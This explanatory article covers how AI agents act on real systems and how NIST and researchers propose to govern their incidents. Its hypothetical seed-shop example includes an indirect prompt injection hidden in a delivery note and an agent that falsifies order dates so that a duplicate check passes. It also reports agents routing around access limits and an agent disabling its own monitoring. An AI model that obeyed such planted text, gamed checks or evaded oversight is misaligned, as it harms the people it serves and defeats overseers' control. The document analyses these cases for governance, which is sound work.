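# Agentic AI systems that act on real-world systems, and how to govern them

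## How an AI agent works

An AI agent system, or agent, is software that pursues a goal by acting on other computer systems, with a generative AI model choosing the actions. A 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, describes such a system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding, the software that equips the model to take discretionary actions. Agents write and run code, move money and change files, sometimes on servers that belong to somebody else. An agent's mistake can therefore cause damage before anyone reads its output.

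Operators, the organisations that run agents and set their tasks and limits, have to decide who does what when an agent causes such damage. They can decide this in advance or once the harm has begun. Which is wiser depends a good deal on how agents work and where they fail.

### The working parts

An AI agent is built around a model, usually a large language model. By itself, the model takes in text and puts out text, as *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) explains, so it cannot delete a database record on its own. The scaffolding, which many engineers call the "harness", sends the model its input, looks in the output for a request to act, carries the request out and feeds the result back. Some authors use "scaffold" for what exists before a run starts and "harness" for the software that runs it, but Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification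 of the Agent Harness*, find that the two overlap in practice because the running software keeps reassembling the scaffold's contents. The choice of harness can also affect performance. In a comparison those authors cite, the same model scored 2% on a set of 50 programming tasks with one harness and 12% with another, although the comparison did not hold computing effort equal.

The scaffolding gives the model a list of software tools, which are functions such as "run this database command" or "fetch this web page", each with a description of the input it takes. To use a tool, the model produces text in a fixed format. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), this format turns a suggestion into a call that a machine can execute. Most systems worth acting on also require a login, so the agent needs credentials, meaning passwords, access keys or tokens that identify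 an account. A database checks the credential and the account's permissions, but it cannot check whether the command is sensible or who originated it.

A bare model retains nothing between calls, so the scaffolding has to supply the memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides this memory into a context window (the text the model receives on a given call), a scratchpad for working notes, and a long-term store such as a database. The context window is limited in size, and the scaffolding determines what goes into it. Many agents also keep an explicit plan. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies, lists planning workflows alongside the model, external tools, data sources and memory.

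The environment is where the agent's actions take place, which may be a test folder, a company's live database or the open internet. An action affects what NIST calls external state when it makes a persistent change outside the agent system. To keep such changes from spreading, operators can run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes cloud sandboxes that have their own snapshot of the files, restrict network traffic and cap computing resources.

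A sandbox differs from a permission rule, though the two are easily confused. A permission rule sets what the agent may do freely, what needs a person's approval and what it may not do at all. Gertler and colleagues distinguish the two because either can fail while the other holds. An agent can destroy anything inside a sandbox without escaping it, and approval rules cannot restrain a process that has already escaped.

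### One task, step by step

Suppose a small shop sells seeds online. For some weeks, its checkout page recorded some orders twice when customers pressed the button twice. The owner asks an agent to remove the duplicates from the database, which holds 4,200 orders. The agent has a credential for the database and two software tools, one that runs database commands and one that writes to the agent's own notes file.

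1. The scaffolding sends the model the task and the descriptions of the two software tools. The model's output is a command that lists the columns of the order table. The scaffolding runs it and adds the answer to the context: order number, customer, items, date, payment reference, delivery note.
2. The model now produces a search for orders in which customer, items and date all match. The database returns 38 pairs.
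3. Next comes a command that fetches the full records of those pairs. In 31 of them both orders carry the same payment reference, so the customer paid once and the shop recorded it twice. In the other seven the references differ. Those customers paid twice, and may well have wanted two lots of seeds.
4. The agent writes 31 order numbers into its notes file for deletion and sets the seven doubtful pairs aside for the owner. The file belongs to the agent system. Outside it nothing has changed yet, unless one counts a few lines in the database's log.
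5. The model produces a command that deletes the 31 surplus orders, and the scaffolding executes it. This is the first step that changes external state. The database reports that it has removed 31 records.
6. The agent counts the orders, gets 4,169, and repeats its earlier search, which now finds only the seven doubtful pairs. The model writes a summary for the owner that contains no further request to act, and the scaffolding ends the run.

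In every pass, the agent observes, chooses an action, executes it and reads the result. The model chooses only in the sense that it generates text naming an action. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic describe a simple version as a while-loop, a few lines of code that alternate between calling the model and calling software tools. Without the recount in step 6, the model would have only its own earlier output to go on. In *Building effective agents*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's advice that an agent should get "ground truth" from its environment at each step. Anthropic also says that developers commonly add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of passes.

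In step 5, as in step 2, the model outputs a database command and the scaffolding runs it. The scaffolding treats the deletion differently only if someone has written a rule for it, such as one requiring the owner's approval for any command that removes records. The first change to external state doesn't have to look dangerous. If the agent had made a backup copy of the order table inside the shop's database before the deletion, that copy would have been the first change.

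### Three ways the same task can go wrong

The simplest failure is a factual mistake. If the agent stops investigating after step 2, treats all 38 pairs as duplicates and deletes one order from each, seven customers will receive half of what they paid for. This can happen even though nobody attacked the shop and the agent was working on the task the owner intended. The deletions will also look successful, because the database reports 38 deletions and a repeat of the search finds no pairs left.

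Suppose a rival of the shop attempts an indirect prompt injection. He buys a packet of seeds and types a paragraph into the delivery-note box, worded like a system notice, saying that last week's orders are test data and that any assistant cleaning the database must delete them. His order happens to be one of the pairs, so when the agent fetches the full records in step 3, the paragraph enters the context window alongside the owner's instruction, and the model receives both as text. If the model's next output follows the paragraph, the scaffolding turns that output into a working command, and the deletion goes through on the shop's own credential. The injection is indirect because the rival never addressed the agent or had access to the database, but only left text where the agent would read it. Gertler and colleagues attribute much of an agent's exposure to attack to this path from outside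 content to context to action. Developers have responded with an instruction hierarchy, under which the model should give the operator's words more weight than a stranger's. This helps, but the model must still apply the ranking correctly every time.

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means meeting the letter of a goal or score in a way its author did not intend. Suppose the owner adds a test that the job is done when the shop's duplicate report, which matches orders by customer, items and date, shows zero pairs. After step 5 it shows seven. The agent changes the date of one order in each remaining pair by a day, so the report drops to zero and the run ends, but seven orders now have false dates. Unlike the agent that deleted 38 orders, this one may have had every fact right. The software need not be malicious or cunning, since a process that looks for ways to pass a test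 may find one that passes it without doing the job. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that ASD has warned of shortcuts or loopholes that technically achieve an objective but conflict with what the user intended.

NIST classifies indirect prompt injection as an adversarial attack and specification gaming as a risk from uncompromised models. The two cannot be distinguished at the database, because in each of the three cases it receives valid commands from an account authorized to issue them.

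### Least privilege

Least privilege is a long-standing principle in computer security that an account should have only the access its task needs. US guidance from October 2026 applies this principle to agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the guidance recommends that operators limit an agent's access to sensitive information, systems and tools to what its intended tasks require, and let it reach only network addresses on a strict list.

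The seed shop's agent does not need to read delivery notes or change dates to find and delete duplicates, so the owner could remove both permissions from its account. The agent would then never see the rival's paragraph. The owner could also replace the general database command with a narrow software tool that deletes an order only when another order has the same payment reference, which would have saved the seven genuine orders.

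Writing "never delete a paid order" into the agent's instructions would not be enough. Gertler and colleagues point out that such guidance is only more text for the model to read, and that a mandatory check has to be outside the model's discretion. The account's rights are a check of this kind.

Least privilege can make an agent less useful, and it can't remove every risk. Developers can build a narrow tool for deleting duplicate orders only if they already know how to identify a duplicate, and people often give a task to an agent because they haven't worked that out. Tighter limits may also block access that the agent turns out to need. Some dangerous power remains if the task requires it. For example, an account that can delete 31 duplicate orders through a general command can also delete valid ones.

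### NIST and the stages of incident response

Organisations need a way to handle the failures that get past the limits. Much of the American guidance on this comes from NIST, an agency of the Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods, technical standards and guidelines. NIST does not license AI systems or punish those who run them badly. Non-governmental organisations can use its general guide to computer security incidents, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), "on a voluntary basis". The agent practices of October 2026, which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), are also voluntary. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* predicts that these practices will nonetheless become a benchmark for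 judging whether a company designed or deployed its AI reasonably.

The October practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They closely follow ordinary computer security, and the shop's 38 deletions will illustrate each stage.

To prepare, the owner decides before the agent's first run who may shut it down, where the logs go and how to restore the database. Nelson and colleagues give backups their highest priority rating, and recommend that an organisation's policy name the roles with authority to disconnect or shut down its technology. Detection means watching for events that might do harm and declaring an incident when one meets criteria set beforehand. For example, an alert could flag any run that deletes more orders than the checkout fault could explain. Seven customers writing in about missing seeds is also a form of detection, though a slower one,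 and the guide recommends a channel for such outside reports.

The owner responds by stopping the agent, revoking its credential and finding out what happened. The guide warns that a thorough investigation may delay the return to normal business. Investigating an agent depends heavily on the scaffolding's records. The database shows only that 38 orders are missing. A log of every model call and software-tool call would show whether a hostile delivery note entered the context before the deletion or the agent never looked at the payment references, and these two causes need different repairs. Running the agent again is a poor substitute for the log because AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that this difficulty came up at a NIST workshop in May 2026.

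During recovery, the shop restores the seven genuine orders from the backup and removes the cause before the agent runs again. During reporting, it informs the seven customers and any authority that the law requires it to tell. The customers are affected parties because the agent's action affected their interests, although they never deployed it. Reporting is last in the list but need not happen last, since a customer whose order has vanished would like to know before the investigation is complete.

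NIST now advises building all this into an organisation's daily running, but the 2012 edition of its guide presented incident response as a cycle of four phases, carried out now and then by a separate team. Nelson and colleagues dropped that model because, they write, incidents were once rare and usually over within a day or two, whereas now they are frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months. Their reasons come from conventional computer security and do not establish what agents require. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to adapt the guide for AI. Participants at the May workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. In the seed shop, the deletion takes a fraction of a second, and the owner first learns of it from the agent's summary.

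## What separates an agent from a tool

The seed shop's owner could have used a system that only listed the 38 pairs with their payment references and left the deleting to her. That would have been tool-like AI, which returns an answer and leaves every action to a person. (This is different from the software tools that an agent calls.) If tool-like AI can do most of what agents do, few operators need agents, and autonomous incidents become a smaller problem. Researchers were debating whether it can long before language models could run a database command.

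### Karnofsky's proposal and Yudkowsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tool-like AI in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of very capable AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and lets the driver decide whether to take it. He divided the work of such a program into two steps. First it calculates which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. Then a tool-like program summarises the calculation for the user, whereas an agent executes A. Karnofsky believed that in most or all modern software, programmers could separate the two steps and so choose which second step to write.

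Karnofsky expected the same of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do intellectual work in most fields, though he admitted that this was an intuition. Some people argued that a system must act to gather data. He answered that it could treat its existing data as fixed and recommend what to collect next. Others thought that somebody would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. He replied that such a person would also ignore safety theory, so the remedy was security against reckless builders.

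*Tools versus agents*, a post about his proposal, illustrates its appeal with a system asked to "prevent human suffering". The system comes up with two plans, killing everybody and curing all diseases. An agent might carry out the first, while a tool-like system would print it and somebody would reject it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that rejecting a tool's recommendation is harder than it looks. If you ask the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move, the true answer is a search tree of billions of move sequences. If a system proposes a DNA sequence that will yield a cure for cancer, people may have no way to check the claim. Programmers could require understandable answers, but they would then need a rule for choosing explanations by their effect on the user's beliefs, and that rule can also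 go wrong. Yudkowsky borrows a commenter's example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system reports that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Yudkowsky also argued that software does not naturally give advice. A computer reallocates its memory without human approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the few programs that interact with them and overlook the rest.

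All this shows that tool-like AI can do harm, but not that it would do as much harm as an agent. The difference depends on what a person's approval adds, and Yudkowsky conceded that he had made little progress in stating this precisely. He and Karnofsky were discussing systems more intelligent than their users. With less capable systems, what approval adds is often clear. For example, the owner of the seed shop can compare 38 pairs of payment references herself.

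Karnofsky's two steps do exist in current agents. The model produces text, and the scaffolding, which is code that developers write around the model, executes it. Without that code, the same model is tool-like AI.

### The pressure to let software act

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen gives two reasons for turning tools into agents, one of them economic. If a person's check takes half the time of every trading decision, the firm can decide at most twice as fast, however fast its software becomes. In general, if the person accounts for a share *h* of the original time, the maximum speedup is 1/*h*, a result known as Amdahl's law. A competitor who removes the person escapes this limit, and the temptation to do so grows as the software improves, because the person then accounts for more of the delay.

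Human involvement may also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", where humans and computers play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players picked from the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick.

Branwen's other reason is that a system that can choose what to examine, how long to compute and which data to gather next will learn more than one that cannot. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves of human players, then rose from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Branwen also gives a short proof that an agent should perform at least as well as a tool-like system if it has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. The agent can always limit itself to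 communicating, so it can do whatever the tool-like system does.

The proof concerns performance and does not consider harm. Many of the "actions" that Branwen lists, such as selecting training examples, also change nothing outside the developer's own computers. A translation program trained this way is still tool-like when someone uses it. The learning argument is a reason for developers to borrow methods from agents, but not for a shop to give an AI system its database password.

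The industry has moved in the direction the economic argument predicts. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists several company announcements. Salesforce aimed to deploy a billion agents by the end of 2025, Microsoft added autonomous agents to its business software, and Anthropic enabled Claude to move a cursor and click. These announcements show what companies hoped to sell, not what the agents achieved. Still, they count against Karnofsky's view that tool-like AI should be the default picture of the future.

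### Bounded services and Scientist AI

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) defended an idea similar to Karnofsky's, but without requiring a person to take every action. In his model, AI provides services, which are tasks with limited resources and a definite end. His example of a safe service is translation, where the task ends once the system has translated the text. Deep knowledge of history or chemistry might improve the translation, but it would give the system no reason to plan beyond that task. General capability would come from many such services together, including the service of developing new ones, and agents would be one kind of product among others.

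Drexler also has an answer to the manipulative adviser. Let *V* be the value of the outcome. An adviser optimised simply for results would choose its message to maximise

P(accept) × E[*V* | advice taken] + (1 − P(accept)) × E[*V* | advice refused].

The adviser can raise this sum by frightening or flattering the client into accepting its advice. An adviser optimised for results given acceptance would maximise only E[*V* | advice taken]. This quantity doesn't include the probability of acceptance, so the adviser gains nothing by manipulating the client. That doesn't guarantee good advice. Drexler says that avoiding options with perverse effects still depends on how well the system assesses them, and he expects competition to favour advisers that please their users.

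Drexler answers the argument from speed by separating tactical decisions from strategic ones. In missile defence or financial trading, a delay can lose the contest, so people will hand control to AI systems. Strategic decisions have higher stakes but usually leave time, so leaders can let AI systems suggest options and make the choice themselves. That is plausible for generals and chief executives, but it applies less well to the seed shop, where removing duplicate orders is neither urgent nor strategic and the owner delegates it because checking is tedious. Drexler grants that people will want systems that plan and act in the world, and he warns that linked services might behave like an agent that nobody designed.

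The most prominent recent proposal in this family is "Scientist AI", which Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues set out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They want a system that not only leaves out the step that executes actions, as Karnofsky proposed, but also has no goals of its own. They would therefore train it to explain observations instead of imitating or pleasing people. One component would generate theories that might account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Scientists could consult the system in their research, and operators could use it as a guardrail that blocks an agent's proposed action if it estimates that the action is too likely to cause harm.

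Most of the older objections still apply. Branwen regarded the danger of planning inside a tool-like system as mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, a language model trained to predict text, could imitate agents. Bengio's training method is meant to prevent such imitation, but it cannot stop a customer from adding scaffolding that turns the system's answers into actions. A business that wants a job done may also not be content with a probability. The guardrail avoids this commercial objection because people can use it without giving up agents, but it has to forecast what an action will do, often with little time. In the seed shop, it would have had to work out that seven customers who paid twice probably meant to. Bengio and colleagues offered a research plan, and testing how well such a guardrail forecasts would require a working system.

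### Degrees of agency

Drexler found "no bright line between agents and non-agents", and several governance researchers have given up looking for one. They ask instead how much agency a system has, and what kind.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, name four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification** is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without being told how.
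- **Directness of impact** is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- **Goal-directedness** is the degree to which it acts as if somebody had designed or trained it for a quantifiable objective.
- **Long-term planning** is the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach far ahead.

They illustrate the idea with a literature review. The user of a search engine has to type queries, read papers and compile the results, whereas a more agentic system needs only the topic. Underspecification is much greater with the more agentic system, but directness of impact hardly changes, because a person still has to read the review and act on it.

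In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues prefer the word "agenticness". It has four components: how complex a goal the system can achieve, how complex an environment it can work in, how well it adapts to the unexpected, and how far it can carry out tasks without supervision. They saw no clear line between agents and GPT-4, then a leading model, which was knowledgeable but could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks.

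Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compared seven definitions of an agent from computer science and identified four properties, which are autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect an environment), goal complexity and generality. Their autonomy scale adapts the one engineers use for self-driving cars, and starts with a system that can do only what its principal tells it to do.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng and colleagues (2025), defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. At the lowest level the user is an operator, the person at the controls. At successively higher levels the user becomes a collaborator, a consultant, an approver and finally an observer. Developers can set the level to suit the job. Feng and colleagues also propose "autonomy certificates", which an outside body would issue to tell other developers how an agent behaves.

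Definitions of agency and autonomy differ in how they classify a factory robot. Chan and colleagues call many such robots highly autonomous because they run for long periods without a human operator, but deny them agency because their actions affect only the product they are making. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as part of agency itself. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, quotes a third meaning of autonomy from Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook. Under that definition, a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own observation and learning, so a robot repeating a fixed routine has almost none. A law that demanded extra oversight of "highly autonomous systems" would cover the robot or miss it, depending on which definition the drafters used.

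They also disagree about breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include generality as one of their four dimensions. Shavit and colleagues separate it from agenticness, though not very consistently, because their measure of goal complexity includes how wide a range of goals a system can achieve. NIST draws a line at the scaffolding because it has to say which systems its guidance covers.

### Four systems compared

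The table rates four familiar kinds of system on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions. The ratings are rough judgements about typical versions, and changing a system's settings could alter any of them.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation service | Low: translates what the user submits, then stops | Low: returns text | Low: one bounded task | Low: one task, on any subject |
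| Chatbot with search | Low to medium: chooses its own searches, but waits for each question | Low: reads web pages and rarely changes them | Medium: combines several sources into an answer | High: answers questions in most fields |
| Coding agent that needs approval | Medium: plans its own steps, but waits before running commands | High: can change or delete files once the user agrees | High: many steps that depend on one another | Medium: most kinds of programming |
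| Unattended purchasing agent | High: compares, orders and pays without asking | High: spends money and creates obligations | Medium: must balance price, quality and delivery | Low: buys things |

Adding up each row would be misleading. The coding agent rates higher than the purchasing agent on two dimensions and lower on only one, yet the purchasing agent is more likely to do damage before anybody looks, because no one checks its choice before it pays. Chan's directness of impact captures this difference well. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the coding agent's user is an approver, while the purchasing agent's user is at best an observer.

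For an operator planning for incidents, autonomy and efficacy matter most, because they determine whether an action can change somebody's property and whether a person has had a chance to stop it. Goal complexity and generality matter more for preparation, since a system that can do many things in many ways is harder to test beforehand. The translation service may surpass any human translator and still need almost no emergency planning, because a wrong translation can do harm only after somebody relies on it.

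### Is "agent" just a new word for automation?

A sceptic might say that businesses have let software act for decades, and that "agent" is just a new marketing term for it. The objection has some merit. A definition from the 1995 edition of Russell and Norvig, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include in their comparison, counts as an agent anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, including a thermostat. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish agents that only execute predefined workflows, and may need little oversight, from those that act independently.

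Automation without a language model can do the same damage. If the seed shop had run a nightly script that deleted one order from every pair with the same customer, items and date, it would have removed the seven genuine orders just as the careless agent did. Such automation can also act quickly. Branwen mentions the trading firm Knight Capital as a case in which people struggled to find the fault and intervene while the losses mounted.

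An agent chooses its own steps, while a tool follows steps that people chose in advance. Chan and colleagues separate agentic systems from older work on automated decision-making because people specify the task for an agentic system, but not how to solve it. A properly written script would treat the rival's paragraph in the delivery note only as text, and would never change a date to bring the duplicate report down to zero. If the script did go wrong, an engineer could read it and find the faulty line. An agent works out its steps during the run, so its code does not contain them. Ordinary procedures for software faults should therefore be enough for products that follow fixed steps, even those marketed as agents. The sceptic is right about those products, but wrong about systems in which a model picks the next command.

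Others object to the word on moral grounds. Leufer (2020), whose argument Chan and colleagues discuss, calls AI agency a myth that hides the people responsible. Chan and colleagues share the worry but defend the word, arguing that people who think software cannot have agency will not notice when they are giving up their own. Using the word does not excuse anyone either, since the law can hold an employer liable for negligent hiring when an employee does harm.

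### Advice that people always follow

A tool-like system may seem to be an agent in practice if users do whatever it recommends. Branwen's example is Google Maps, which Karnofsky chose as his model of safety. Many drivers follow its directions and become "appendages" of the software, which then changes the traffic. It may even make the traffic worse. In Braess's paradox, adding a road can slow every driver when each takes the route that is quickest for him. Drexler likewise accepts that the distinction between adviser and agent can blur, because advice affects the world through the people who take it.

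The drivers still matter. Any driver who sees that the road ahead is flooded can brake, whatever the screen shows. A self-driving car that took its route from the same program would need some other way to detect the water. The objection does show that a person in the loop is a safeguard only to the extent that they pay attention. Branwen describes signs that work pressure was turning the people who oversee American military drones into rubber stamps.

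The coding agent in the table may also be more autonomous than its medium rating, which assumes that the user reads commands before approving them. If the user approves forty in a morning without reading them, the agent is about as autonomous as the purchasing agent, even though neither the software nor the setting has changed. An operator can get some idea of how often this happens from the times in its approval log, because a user who approves a forty-line command in two seconds can't have read it.

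## How NIST defines agent systems and their incidents

Researchers can treat agency as a matter of degree, but NIST had to define which systems count as agents because it wanted information only about those. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a request for information on agent security, inviting developers, operators and security researchers to answer a list of questions by 9 March. The request is not binding, but its definition matters because NIST and two other agencies reused the wording in October, when they defined the incidents that agents cause.

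### The January request

NIST describes agent systems as capable of "planning and taking autonomous actions that impact real-world systems or environments". They consist of a generative model and the scaffolding that lets it take "a range of discretionary actions". A larger system may contain several sub-agents and the software that coordinates them.

NIST does not define "discretionary". It most naturally means that the model chooses among actions that nobody fixed in advance, as the seed shop's agent did when it fetched the payment references. Discretion comes in degrees, so the word brings back some of the vagueness that the list of parts removes. NIST also warns that operators can deploy these systems with little or no human oversight, but its definition does not require this. A coding agent whose user approves every command is still an agent system.

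The request is narrower than the definition. NIST asked only about systems capable of affecting external state, meaning persistent changes outside the agent system itself. It did not want general comments on generative AI, or on chatbots and retrieval systems that nobody has set up to act autonomously. It also left out the misuse of agents for cyberattacks, which it covers in other guidance, and ordinary software flaws such as a faulty login check. What remained were three kinds of risk that come from having a machine-learning model inside the system:

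- **Adversarial data.** An attacker feeds the model hostile material, either while it is in use (indirect prompt injection) or during training (data poisoning).
- **Backdoored models.** Somebody has deliberately built a hidden behaviour into the model.
- **Uncompromised models that still do harm.** Nobody has tampered with anything, but the model games its goal or pursues an objective its developers did not intend.

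The distinction between adversarial data and backdoors is loose. Four days later, NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* moved data poisoning from the category of attacks to that of insecure models. This is reasonable because poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor. Uncompromised models are more firmly separated from the other categories, and NIST's later definitions depend on that separation.

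Even there, NIST counted only threats to confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three things computer security traditionally protects. The agent that falsified seven order dates damaged the integrity of the shop's records. But an agent that spent the shop's savings on a pallet of compost, a purchase that looked sensible but was unwanted, might damage none of the three.

### Five systems at the boundary

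Applying the request to particular systems shows which of its words do the work.

| System | Generative model | Chooses its own actions | Can change external state | Inside the January request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval chatbot | Yes | Hardly | No | No |
| Scheduled script | No | No | Yes | No |
| Robot controller without a generative model | No | Yes, within its range of movement | Yes | No |
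| Sandboxed coding agent | Yes | Yes | Depends on the sandbox | Doubtful |
| Purchasing agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A retrieval chatbot searches a company's documents and passes the relevant pages to a model, which writes an answer. NIST also left such systems out of a February paper on agent identity, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards*. If developers give the chatbot a tool that issues refunds, it becomes an agent system, although the customer sees the same chat window.

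The seed shop's nightly script can do more damage than the chatbot, but it falls outside NIST's definition because it has no model. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* likewise contrasts conventional scripts with systems that gather information, reason over it and act. A script that uses a language model to check each incoming email for spam and archives the ones it flags is harder to classify. It uses a generative model and makes a lasting change to the mailbox, but a choice between two labels is hardly "a range" of actions. A hostile email could still cause the model to choose the wrong label, so the script's owner has to worry about prompt injection whether or not NIST would call the script an agent.

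The warehouse robot falls outside the definition only because its controller has no generative model, even though it may plan routes, avoid obstacles and run all day unattended. The exclusion reflects what NIST wanted to ask about, not how dangerous the robot is. A controller that has learned by trial and error can also find ways to raise its score without doing the intended task, and a robot arm can break someone's wrist.

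The sandboxed coding agent clearly meets the definition. Whether NIST's request covers it depends on where the agent system ends. If the sandbox is part of the system, the files in it are internal and disappear when the operator deletes the sandbox. But NIST asked about systems *capable* of affecting external state, and an agent is capable of that if its sandbox has a forgotten network connection. The operator would have to test the sandbox to know whether the agent can affect anything outside it.

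The purchasing agent is easy, because a payment persists in the bank's records and the seller's.

### Harm without an attacker

Anthropic (2026) answered the request on 9 March, writing that "AI agent" has no rigorous, settled definition and that this is in some ways healthy because developers are still trying out very different designs. Its working description of an agent was an AI system that can determine what actions to take and then take them on a user's behalf. Anthropic's acceptance of a loose definition is unsurprising, since it sells agents and argued in the same response against overly prescriptive policy. It did, however, ask NIST for more definitions related to failures.

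Its complaint was that NIST's published guidance covered outsiders who attack an AI system and people who deliberately misuse one, but not an agent that works properly, stays within its permissions and still does harm. It gave three examples:

- A user asks an agent to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person". He wants to lose only the emails that meet both conditions, and the agent deletes every email that meets either.
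- An agent without email access finds that it can pass on a message by writing it into the description of a calendar invitation.
- An agent whose operator has barred it from the personnel system works out salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage.

Anthropic found that NIST's publications, taken together, left out the agent itself as a cause of harm. All seven sample incidents in NIST's incident-response guide begin with "an attacker". NIST's guidance on misuse excludes accidental harm in a footnote. The April 2024 draft of its generative AI profile listed misaligned goals as a risk, but the final version, published three months later, omitted the passage. Anthropic thought each of these limits was sensible on its own.

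This was a fair point about the guidance, though the NIST request that Anthropic was answering had already listed uncompromised models among the risks. The request lacked a way to describe harm that breaches no security property. The salary agent, for example, read only documents it had permission to read.

NIST took up the problem at a workshop on 14 May. The invitation, reproduced in PACC's *NIST Workshop on AI Incident Management*, described AI systems as "both targets and sources of risk". Raunak and Cihon (2026) turned this distinction into two categories in their workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*. In an "AI cybersecurity incident", somebody compromises the security of an AI system, for example by prompt injection or by stealing the model. In an "AI-induced incident", the development, use or malfunction of AI causes harm.

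What Anthropic's three agents did could now be classified as AI-induced incidents. But the category also included deliberate misuse, such as using a model to help create a bioweapon. It therefore grouped problems that need different responses, since police can arrest a criminal who uses an agent to commit a crime, but a legitimate business whose agent misbehaves needs someone to fix it.

Other events belong in both categories. When the rival's paragraph leads the seed shop's agent to delete last week's orders, the agent is the target of an attack and also carries out the deletion. MeriTalk reports that NIST is still considering dividing its incident guide into a Part A for cybersecurity incidents and a possible Part B for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

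### AI becomes SI

On 29 September, before NIST published its next definitions, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order's text, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their reports, websites and letters. Agencies need not alter older documents, so the January request still refers to "AI agents", while the October guidance refers to "SI agents". CAISI is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

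Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, however, Trump's order uses "super intelligence" (SI) for the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of AI. That definition, given in U.S. Code's *Definitions* for one chapter of federal law, includes any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, for objectives that people have set, so it would cover a program that recommends films.

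Hindustan Times describes the change as an attempt to improve the technology's image, and Trump had told the United Nations a week earlier that "artificial" makes it "sound fake". The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of SI, so the term may later gain a distinct meaning. Until then, calling a system an "SI agent" does not indicate how capable it is.

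### Control incidents and near-misses

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of agents. Its definitions repeat the January sentence about a generative model and scaffolding, except that SI agents now "typically" contain a generative model. The warehouse robot, which the January wording excluded, could therefore count as an SI agent under the October wording. The agencies did not have such a robot in mind, though, because they wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision.

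The central new term is "SI control incident", an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those limits may be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight.

This definition is broader than earlier ones. Unlike Raunak and Cihon's AI-induced incident, a control incident need not cause harm. It also need not change anything outside the agent system, because the agencies include actions during development and actions that affect no outside party. A coding agent that disables its own monitoring inside a sandbox could therefore cause a control incident, even if nothing escapes the sandbox and the operator later deletes everything.

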